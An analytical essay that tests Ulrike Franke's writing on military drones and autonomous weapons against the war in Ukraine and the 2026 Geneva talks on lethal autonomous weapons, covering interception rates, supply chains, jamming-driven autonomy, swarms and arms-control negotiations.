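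Ukraine has had to develop its defences against drones while under heavy attack. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted about 56,700 Russian air attacks in 2025, more than four times as many as in 2024, and 96% of them involved long-range drones. The share of these drones that Ukraine intercepted fell from 98% in February to 80% in October. By April 2026 it had risen to 89%, and in June the foundation found that interception was improving faster than Russian drone numbers were growing.

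Much of the improvement came from cheap drones that hunt other drones. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that Ukraine, by combining them with passive sensors and mobile gun teams, turned a severe imbalance between the costs of defence and attack into rough parity. Franke mentioned "drones that fight drones" in 2023, but only in a list alongside net throwers and trained birds of prey.

Many drones get through even when the interception rate is good. In April 2026, 722 got past Ukraine's defences, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Civilian casualties in May were the highest of any month in four years. Drones were not the only cause, as Ukraine had stopped just 17% of ballistic missiles in April.

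### Chinese parts, volunteers and companies

Franke sees dependence on China as a weakness that Ukraine shares with the West. By 2016, DJI made two-thirds of the world's consumer drones, after low Chinese prices pushed Western competitors out of the market. By 2025, Chinese companies also made most of the components, including the motors and video transmitters in drones that Ukraine built itself. Ukrainians complained of defective parts, and some suspected sabotage. China's restrictions on exports of important components during its trade war with the United States also affected Ukraine.

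Franke worries most about a war in which China directly supports the other side and stops deliveries. In Forces News' *Drone wars are here*, she argued that Britain should build up its own production now because expanding it on a massive scale would be much harder.

Ukraine has begun a deliberate move away from Chinese drones and components, according to Molloy, and is replacing the Mavic with a Ukrainian model nicknamed the "Shmavik". But a Ukrainian drone with a Chinese motor still depends on China, and Kostiuk and colleagues still consider it essential that Ukraine become more self-sufficient in supply. Russia has less reason to worry about relying on China, which remains the most important supporter of its drone production.

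Cheap drones have also drawn civilians into the war. Ukrainian volunteers began adapting them after Russia's first attack in 2014, and one hobbyist group, Aerorozvidka, developed a drone that the armed forces were using by 2022. Drone videos made people far from the front feel close to the fighting, and many gave money to buy more drones. Franke regards this involvement as a challenge for democracies as well as a strength. Engaged citizens can put pressure on diplomacy, and an opponent can exploit their involvement to divide a society.

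She is more worried about companies. She told the International Relations and Defence Committee that in some areas, such as cloud computing and satellite internet, only private companies had been able to provide what Ukraine needed. In Oxford she asked whether such companies would be loyal to Western causes or to their shareholders, and compared them to the East India Company. The Eastern Europe Studies Centre reports that SpaceX had already limited Ukraine's military use of Starlink in 2023, and that Ukrainian forces sometimes changed their operations because of Elon Musk's decisions about where the service would work.

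Franke predicted in 2023 that Ukraine would become a serious player in the drone industry "once the war ends", but it became one sooner. Van Vynckt counts around 500 Ukrainian companies working on aerial systems in 2025, in a defence sector that had fewer than ten companies in 2022. In November 2026, with the war still going on, DW's *Ukraine's expertise comes in handy for international drone alliances* (2026) reported that Germany and other countries were expanding their drone partnerships with Ukraine.

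### "Already the last war"

Franke wants Western forces to prepare for drones in every future conflict, but not to treat the war in Ukraine as the model. She told Forces News that Ukraine is, in a way, "already the last war". In her 2025 article, she suggested the war might be "a peak moment for drone warfare".

Her reasons concern the conditions of this war. The two armies are fighting over land, at distances that small drones can cover. Air defences have kept crewed aircraft away for long periods. Ukraine has used FPV drones to make up for a shortage of ammunition, although an anti-tank weapon is usually better against a tank. Both sides have been able to get civilian drones from China.

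A war over Taiwan would be very different, because quadcopters could not cover the distances at sea and China would be unlikely to supply its opponents. Better defences might also make drones less useful everywhere. Franke therefore thought it could be a "dangerous miscalculation" to conclude that small, cheap drones had beaten larger and more sophisticated ones. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, is similarly cautious, arguing in Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield* that drones have to work with other weapons.

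Events since then have weakened the idea of a peak. Shortages explain why Ukraine turned to drones, but they don't explain as well why both sides kept using more of them. Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine began from weakness but rejects the phrase "poor man's airpower", because he thinks the resulting methods would help NATO too. Molloy also considers the change structural rather than temporary.

In 2026, Iran used large numbers of Shahed-type drones against American forces and the infrastructure of US allies across the Middle East. This is the clearest evidence that mass attacks with long-range, single-use drones do not depend on the conditions in Ukraine. The use of quadcopters and short-range FPV drones may still depend on those conditions, and Franke's example of Taiwan was about these drones.

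### The dispute over a revolution

In a 2026 paper, Zagorodnyuk applies almost the same test for a revolution in military affairs as Franke does in her thesis, but he also requires that established methods stop working.

He finds all of this in Ukraine. Armies now use precise weapons by the million, though such weapons were once scarce and expensive. Fighter aircraft may control the upper air but not the lowest few hundred metres, where small drones fly. Troops who gather for a large attack suffer losses before they meet the enemy's ground forces, so Russia often attacks with a handful of soldiers at a time. Ukrainian software called Delta combines reports from drones, other sensors and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield. Many units repair and modify their own drones, so their fighting strength depends partly on their ability to adapt. Franke makes a similar argument about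 industry.

In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, an article for the US Army War College, Mandle reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that drones have not changed strategic outcomes, are becoming less effective because of countermeasures, and still need human operators. Millions of drones have not made up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. He cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10% to 15% of vehicles, and that most FPV strikes hit armour that mines or missiles have already stopped.

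However, Mandle's evidence is out of date. He appears to have written around the start of 2025, since he mentions announcements from December 2024 and treats peace talks in 2025 as still to come. Molloy, whose research runs to mid-2026, reports that small tactical drones account for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment and about 80% of battlefield casualties. Her figures cover more types of drone and include damaged equipment, so they do not directly refute his, but they are a better guide to the current war.

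Mandle and Molloy also disagree about the significance of the Unmanned Systems Forces, which Ukraine created as a separate branch of its armed forces. Mandle treats this as a return to central control after a period of improvisation, while Molloy sees an unprecedented transformation. Molloy's reading is more convincing, because a new branch with its own specialist careers is unlikely to be a temporary adaptation.

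Mandle's argument is stronger on strategy, since neither side has won the war with drones. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, likewise sees a tactical revolution but questions its strategic effect. But avoiding defeat is also a strategic outcome. Black, who told the Lords he leaned towards "evolutionary", thought Ukraine's drone boats had been among the most strategically decisive drones of the war. They had helped stop Russia from blockading grain exports and landing troops near Odesa, which freed Ukrainian soldiers to fight in the east.

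Zagorodnyuk therefore has the better argument about Russia and Ukraine, whose forces now fight and organise themselves differently. He admits that the change is at an early stage and that people rarely recognise such revolutions while they are happening. His argument is weaker for NATO, which he complains has yet to adapt. Lofthouse wrote in January 2025 that drones had not changed NATO's doctrine. Franke's position is between Zagorodnyuk's and Mandle's. She shares Zagorodnyuk's emphasis on rapid adaptation and Mandle's doubt that today's advantages will last, and she told the Lords that the label "revolutionary" was subjective.

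### How soldiers experience the war

Franke found in her thesis that the most fundamental change drones had made was to how combatants experience war. This was clearest for crews who watched people closely from a safe distance. Most drone operators in Ukraine are not safe, because they work in the field, often in a trench near the front, and the enemy hunts them. Commercial drones add to the danger because they transmit the operator's position unless they are modified first. Franke told the committee that this war did not fit the idea of robots fighting while people stay outside the battle space.

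FPV pilots still see their targets up close. Black compared the FPV pilot, who watches a vehicle through a headset until the drone hits it, to a sniper. Those who launch Shaheds at Ukrainian cities are far away and safe, but Franke likened this to firing missiles. The long-range FPV control that Zagorodnyuk describes could again let pilots watch their targets closely from a safe distance, as the American crews of large armed drones did.

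The greater change is for the soldiers under the drones. Ukrainian soldiers have called FPV drones their "biggest threat", according to Molloy, and the danger limits their movement to and from the trenches. Black spoke of a "panopticon effect", in which soldiers feel that the enemy is always watching and that any movement or phone signal may bring an attack. The thesis examined three countries that flew drones over opponents who had few or none, whereas soldiers on both sides in Ukraine live under them.

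Her finding therefore applies to far more combatants than it did in 2018, though most of them have become more exposed rather than safer. The evidence so far is mainly reports from soldiers and analysts.

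## 2016 to 2026: From drones to autonomous weapons

Franke rejected the German critics' claim that armed drones were a first step to autonomous war, but she thinks the weaknesses of remote-controlled drones give armed forces reasons to let machines do more by themselves. She set out those reasons in an article for *Moderne Kriegführung* (Dülffer, Schreiber and colleagues, 2016), an issue of the German journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. In the article, she called the development of autonomous systems "ein Selbstläufer", something that keeps going without a push.

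### Why automation keeps advancing

Almost all military systems in use in 2016 still depended on people. The Bundeswehr's small MIKADO drone could do little by itself except keep its balance in the air. The Heron 1 could take off, land and follow a set route, but it had a crew of three. Franke added that even a machine without a crew would be autonomous only in how it operated, not morally, because its makers would have determined the reasons for what it did. Systems that learn make this less clear, since they may act in ways their makers cannot retrace.

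One of several reasons she gave for the trend is speed, because a missile can arrive before a person can react. The Patriot air defence system can intercept missiles and aircraft without waiting for an order. According to a figure she cited, Israel's Iron Dome stopped more than 90% of the rockets fired from Gaza in November 2012. She stressed that both systems are defensive, tightly limited and not directed at people. The last point is only partly true of Patriot, since enemy aircraft usually have crews.

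Another reason is that a remote-controlled drone has to stay in contact with its ground station, and an enemy can detect, intercept or manipulate that connection. In 2008 US troops found drone videos on the computers of captured Iraqi fighters, who had apparently intercepted them. In December 2011 an American RQ-170 Sentinel, then a secret and very advanced model, disappeared in Iran. The United States said it had probably crashed. Iran displayed an aircraft that appeared almost undamaged and said its cyber forces had hacked and landed it.

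Franke also thought automation could let one operator supervise several drones, which would appeal to states with small armed forces. She suggested more tentatively that armed forces might want to spare drone crews the stress of watching and killing people.

Franke called the trend self-propelling because robotics has both civilian and military uses. Civilian research can contribute to autonomous weapons even if the researchers are not working on weapons. Such research makes the components available, but someone still has to combine them with a warhead and decide to use the weapon. Franke did not treat that decision as inevitable. She wrote that the trend would be hard to stop without broad public discussion and a ban on certain systems and functions.

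### The arguments in "Flash Wars"

In ECFR's *Flash Wars* (2018), Franke defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can carry out the full targeting cycle in a military operation without human intervention. Two years earlier she had written that such weapons existed only in science fiction, but now she wrote that some existing weapons, including Patriot and the Israeli Harpy, at least partly fitted the definition. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives into the radar without a specific order. Both weapons seek targets that a machine can recognise fairly easily, whereas a person or vehicle among trees and houses is much harder to recognise.

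Her title refers to "flash crashes" on stock markets, in which automated trading systems react to one another and prices collapse before people can step in. Autonomous weapons might misread one another in the same way and turn an incident into a war. She thought the danger was greatest in cyberspace, where no physical limits slow an attack down.

Some developers hoped that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians, since machines can process more information and do not commit war crimes out of hatred. Franke noted that optimism about programming the laws of war into them had faded. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robots could fight more ethically than people because they need not protect themselves. Franke had already replied that robots do only what people program them to do, and doubted that armed forces would readily sacrifice such expensive machines. Systems that learn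 from data can also make unpredictable mistakes, and biased data can make them biased.

Franke was interested in swarms mainly as a new way of fighting. Hundreds of drones could attack in waves until they broke through a defence, or spread out as a flying minefield to control enemy territory.

Because armed groups are small and have little bureaucracy, Franke expected them to adopt AI quickly, as they had adopted drones. She thought they were unlikely to get military-grade autonomous weapons but could use civilian technology, such as facial recognition, in attacks. She also expected autonomy to make attackers harder to identify, since there would be no pilot whose nationality or ideology might provide a clue.

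Franke considered the effects on society perhaps the most important. Earlier weapons had increased the distance between people and killing, but an autonomous weapon could remove people from the decision to kill. She quoted the political scientist Frank Sauer, who warned that a society which no longer burdens its conscience with killing in war risks abandoning a basic value of civilisation. In her 2016 article, she had also asked who would be responsible if a machine mistook children with water pistols for soldiers.

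Franke argued that the speed of autonomous weapons could start an arms race even if states agreed not to develop them. Once one state used them, reluctant states would feel they had to follow.

### 2019: Doubts about a ban, and Europe's blind spot

In *Autonomous weapons, AI are future of defence but require ethical debate*, Franke told Brzozowski that autonomy attracts militaries for three reasons: speed, stealth and swarms. Autonomy helps with stealth because a drone that needs no radio link gives off no signal from one. Franke had made this point about radio links before, but *Flash Wars* had left it out.

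She also distinguished intelligence, a system's ability to work out the best way to reach its goals, from autonomy, its freedom to pursue them. An intelligent system can therefore have little autonomy. She said people have learned to trust calculators but should treat AI more like an expert whose advice they still question. Her example was an American Civil Liberties Union test in which facial recognition software identified 28 members of Congress as criminals, a disproportionate number of them people of colour.

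By then she had become sceptical of a ban, because some autonomous systems were already in use, armed forces had reasons to want more, and it was extremely difficult to define what to prohibit. A narrow ban might also make people complacent about its loopholes. She preferred norms and rules on how states use the technology. This was a change of emphasis from 2016, when she had listed a ban on certain systems among the steps needed to stop the trend. She also said that AI surveillance frightened her more at the time than autonomous weapons did, because it was already making mistakes every day.

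Franke told Liechtenstein (2019), in *We are facing an increasing danger of a potential arms race*, that fully autonomous "killer robots" were not yet on the market. She said states first had to decide whether to limit the spread of certain systems, agree on rules for their use or prohibit them.

In December 2019, Franke argued in *Not Smart Enough* (Franke 2019) that Europeans discussed little besides autonomous weapons and neglected the many other military uses of AI, such as searching drone footage, predicting when an aircraft needs a new part, and defending computer networks. France had become the first European state to publish a military AI strategy that September. Germany's national AI strategy had one sentence on security and defence, which left the matter to the defence ministry. The British government defined an autonomous weapon as one able to understand "higher-level intent and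 direction". Few conceivable weapons could meet that test, so Britain could develop what others called autonomous weapons while denying that it was doing so.

The table shows what Franke based her main arguments on in 2018 and 2019.

| Argument | Basis | Evidence from drones? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster warfare | Missile defences already in use | No |
| Flash wars | Analogy with stock markets | No |
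| Fewer civilian deaths | Developers' hopes | No |
| Unpredictable or biased systems | Civilian AI, such as facial recognition | No |
| Swarms | Experts' expectations, civilian displays, military trials | Partly |
| Use by armed groups | Their record of adopting drones | Yes |
| Harder attribution | More attacks that were difficult to trace | Not specifically |
| People removed from the decision to kill | Ethical reasoning | No |
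| Arms race | Reasoning about the advantage of speed | No |

Franke herself noted in 2021 that few states had bought armed drones in response to an enemy, which counts somewhat against the arms race argument. Autonomous weapons might be different if they were so fast that an opponent could only defend against them with its own, but in 2019 that was conjecture.

### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

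Franke's early examples of vulnerable communication links involved interception and hacking. In Ukraine, jamming has made the same weakness a daily problem. Metis' *Sicherheitspolitische Auswirkungen der Digitalisierung* (2018), a German study of digital technology and security, had already listed among the advantages of autonomous weapons that they can operate without control and communication links.

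An FPV drone pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. Jammers are often near valuable targets, and the signal also weakens as the drone descends behind trees or buildings. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last seconds before impact.

Target-following software lets a drone keep closing in on its target even if it loses its connection to the pilot. While the connection still works, the pilot marks a vehicle in the picture. A small computer on the drone then locates the vehicle in each new frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre, and steers to bring it back. When an enemy jams satellite navigation, long-range drones can use a similar method, comparing the ground below with stored images.

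In both cases a person can still choose the target. But a drone that can recognise and follow a vehicle already has much of what it needs to look for one. Franke made this point in 2018 about two demonstrator aircraft, the British Taranis and the French-led nEUROn. Their makers had no official plans to let them attack without human intervention, but the aircraft could already detect targets autonomously, so she thought the next technical step would be easy.

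Operators can also defeat jamming without making the drone autonomous. A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot in control, although it limits where the drone can fly.

### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

In her Oxford lecture in January 2025, Franke named autonomous drones as the theme of the year, according to Lofthouse's paraphrase. These drones could complete their mission without a link to an operator after a certain point in the flight. That is a much lower standard for autonomy than her 2018 definition, because the operator may have chosen the target before the link ended.

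There is good evidence that drones of this kind have spread. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both Russia and Ukraine use AI drones. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes how AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. The agency found that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

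Some cases are harder to classify. RFE/RL's Ukrainian service quotes an enthusiastic description of a system that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it, and guides the drone towards it. A person still makes the decision if the operator has to approve the attack, but otherwise the drone selects the target itself.

Russia appears to have drones that can find, select and strike targets without an operator. It began developing the technology in 2023, and on 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. The designs use cheap, widely available parts, such as a Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. This supports Franke's argument about civilian technology and suggests that armed groups could afford the electronics too.

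The strike on Kyiv is better evidence of autonomous guidance than of autonomous target selection, because a person can choose a building before launch and leave the drone to find its way there. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities to test and calibrate AI guidance for the final approach. He counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones aimed at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. If he is right, better guidance is not sparing civilians, because Russia is developing it by firing at a densely populated city.

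Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few cases but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a stronger claim, calling autonomous weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The two statements are compatible because the ICRC counts any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which would include a Harpy, while the activists were talking about armed drones.

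Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, Kakissis reports. At the end of 2026, machines often guide the weapon after a person has chosen the target. There is much less evidence that machines also choose the target, and it is more about what some drones can do than how often they do it.

### Swarms

According to Lofthouse, Franke said in the same lecture that swarms had looked pretty on social media but had not worked in any military application, despite many earlier boasts. This was a marked change from 2018 and 2019, when she had presented swarms as one of the clearest ways AI could change war.

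Her remark is no longer strictly true. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones in combat. A typical group had three drones, which could determine among themselves when to strike. Such a group meets the definition of a swarm, but it is far smaller than the hundreds of drones Franke imagined in *Flash Wars*.

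Large Russian attacks are not evidence of swarming on that scale, because dozens of drones can approach a city together without exchanging information in flight if people launch them according to a common plan.

### Escalation, attribution and the arms race

No known war has begun as a flash war, in which machines set one another off without any human decision, and the idea remains conjecture. Ukraine is a poor test of it because the two sides were already fighting when they introduced AI drones. *Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, supports part of Franke's reasoning. It describes how AI speeds up military decisions and multiplies potential targets, whereas stability in a crisis depends largely on slowing decisions down. However, the danger it describes is that people will decide too quickly.

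Her argument about attribution has more support, although the problem may arise even without autonomy. When unidentified drones appeared over US air bases in Britain and near a British naval vessel in Hamburg in late 2024, Franke said that nobody really knew where they came from or who was operating them. After the drone attack at Leipzig airport in 2026, the German government took almost a month to blame Russia. A drone with no radio link would be even harder to attribute, since investigators could not trace a signal to its operator.

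In a joint statement in August 2026, the UN and the ICRC described a race towards greater autonomy as "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Both organisations are campaigning for a treaty, but their description fits the war in Ukraine, where both sides have adopted AI drones. Franke's explanation for such a race fits Ukraine less well. She expected states to follow one another because only autonomous weapons would be fast enough to counter other autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, jamming gives each side a reason to want autonomy even if the other has none.

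### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At an expert meeting in May 2014, only Israel and the Czech Republic emphasised the weapons' possible advantages, while five parties explicitly called for a ban. In her 2016 article, Franke repeated Sauer's warning not to mistake this for agreement. He thought that states with an interest in the weapons, including the United States and Russia, might use the slow process to let their opponents' efforts stall.

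By 2018 Franke saw little willingness among states to limit their own options. The European Union had no common position. Austria led a group that wanted a full ban, while France and Germany argued for a compromise.

In 2026 a group of government experts had ten days to work out elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). The draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (ThePrint). The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. But in September the experts adopted a heavily weakened report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

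At the decisive conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules, and a clear majority supported a plan to complete them by 2028. According to Løvold, who works for an organisation that favours a treaty, the text changed during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still included a plan to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were no longer in the text.

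States have until 2028 to develop an instrument, but they have not settled its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen less favorably, according to ABC News. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules in 2026.

The result bears out Sauer's warning and Franke's doubts about states' willingness. But the talks never got far enough to test her other objections to a ban, about whether negotiators could draw a workable line between weapons and whether a narrow ban would make governments complacent. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to look outside the convention. A smaller group of states would not need Russian or American consent to adopt the kind of rules on use that Franke prefers, but those rules would not bind Russia or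 the United States.
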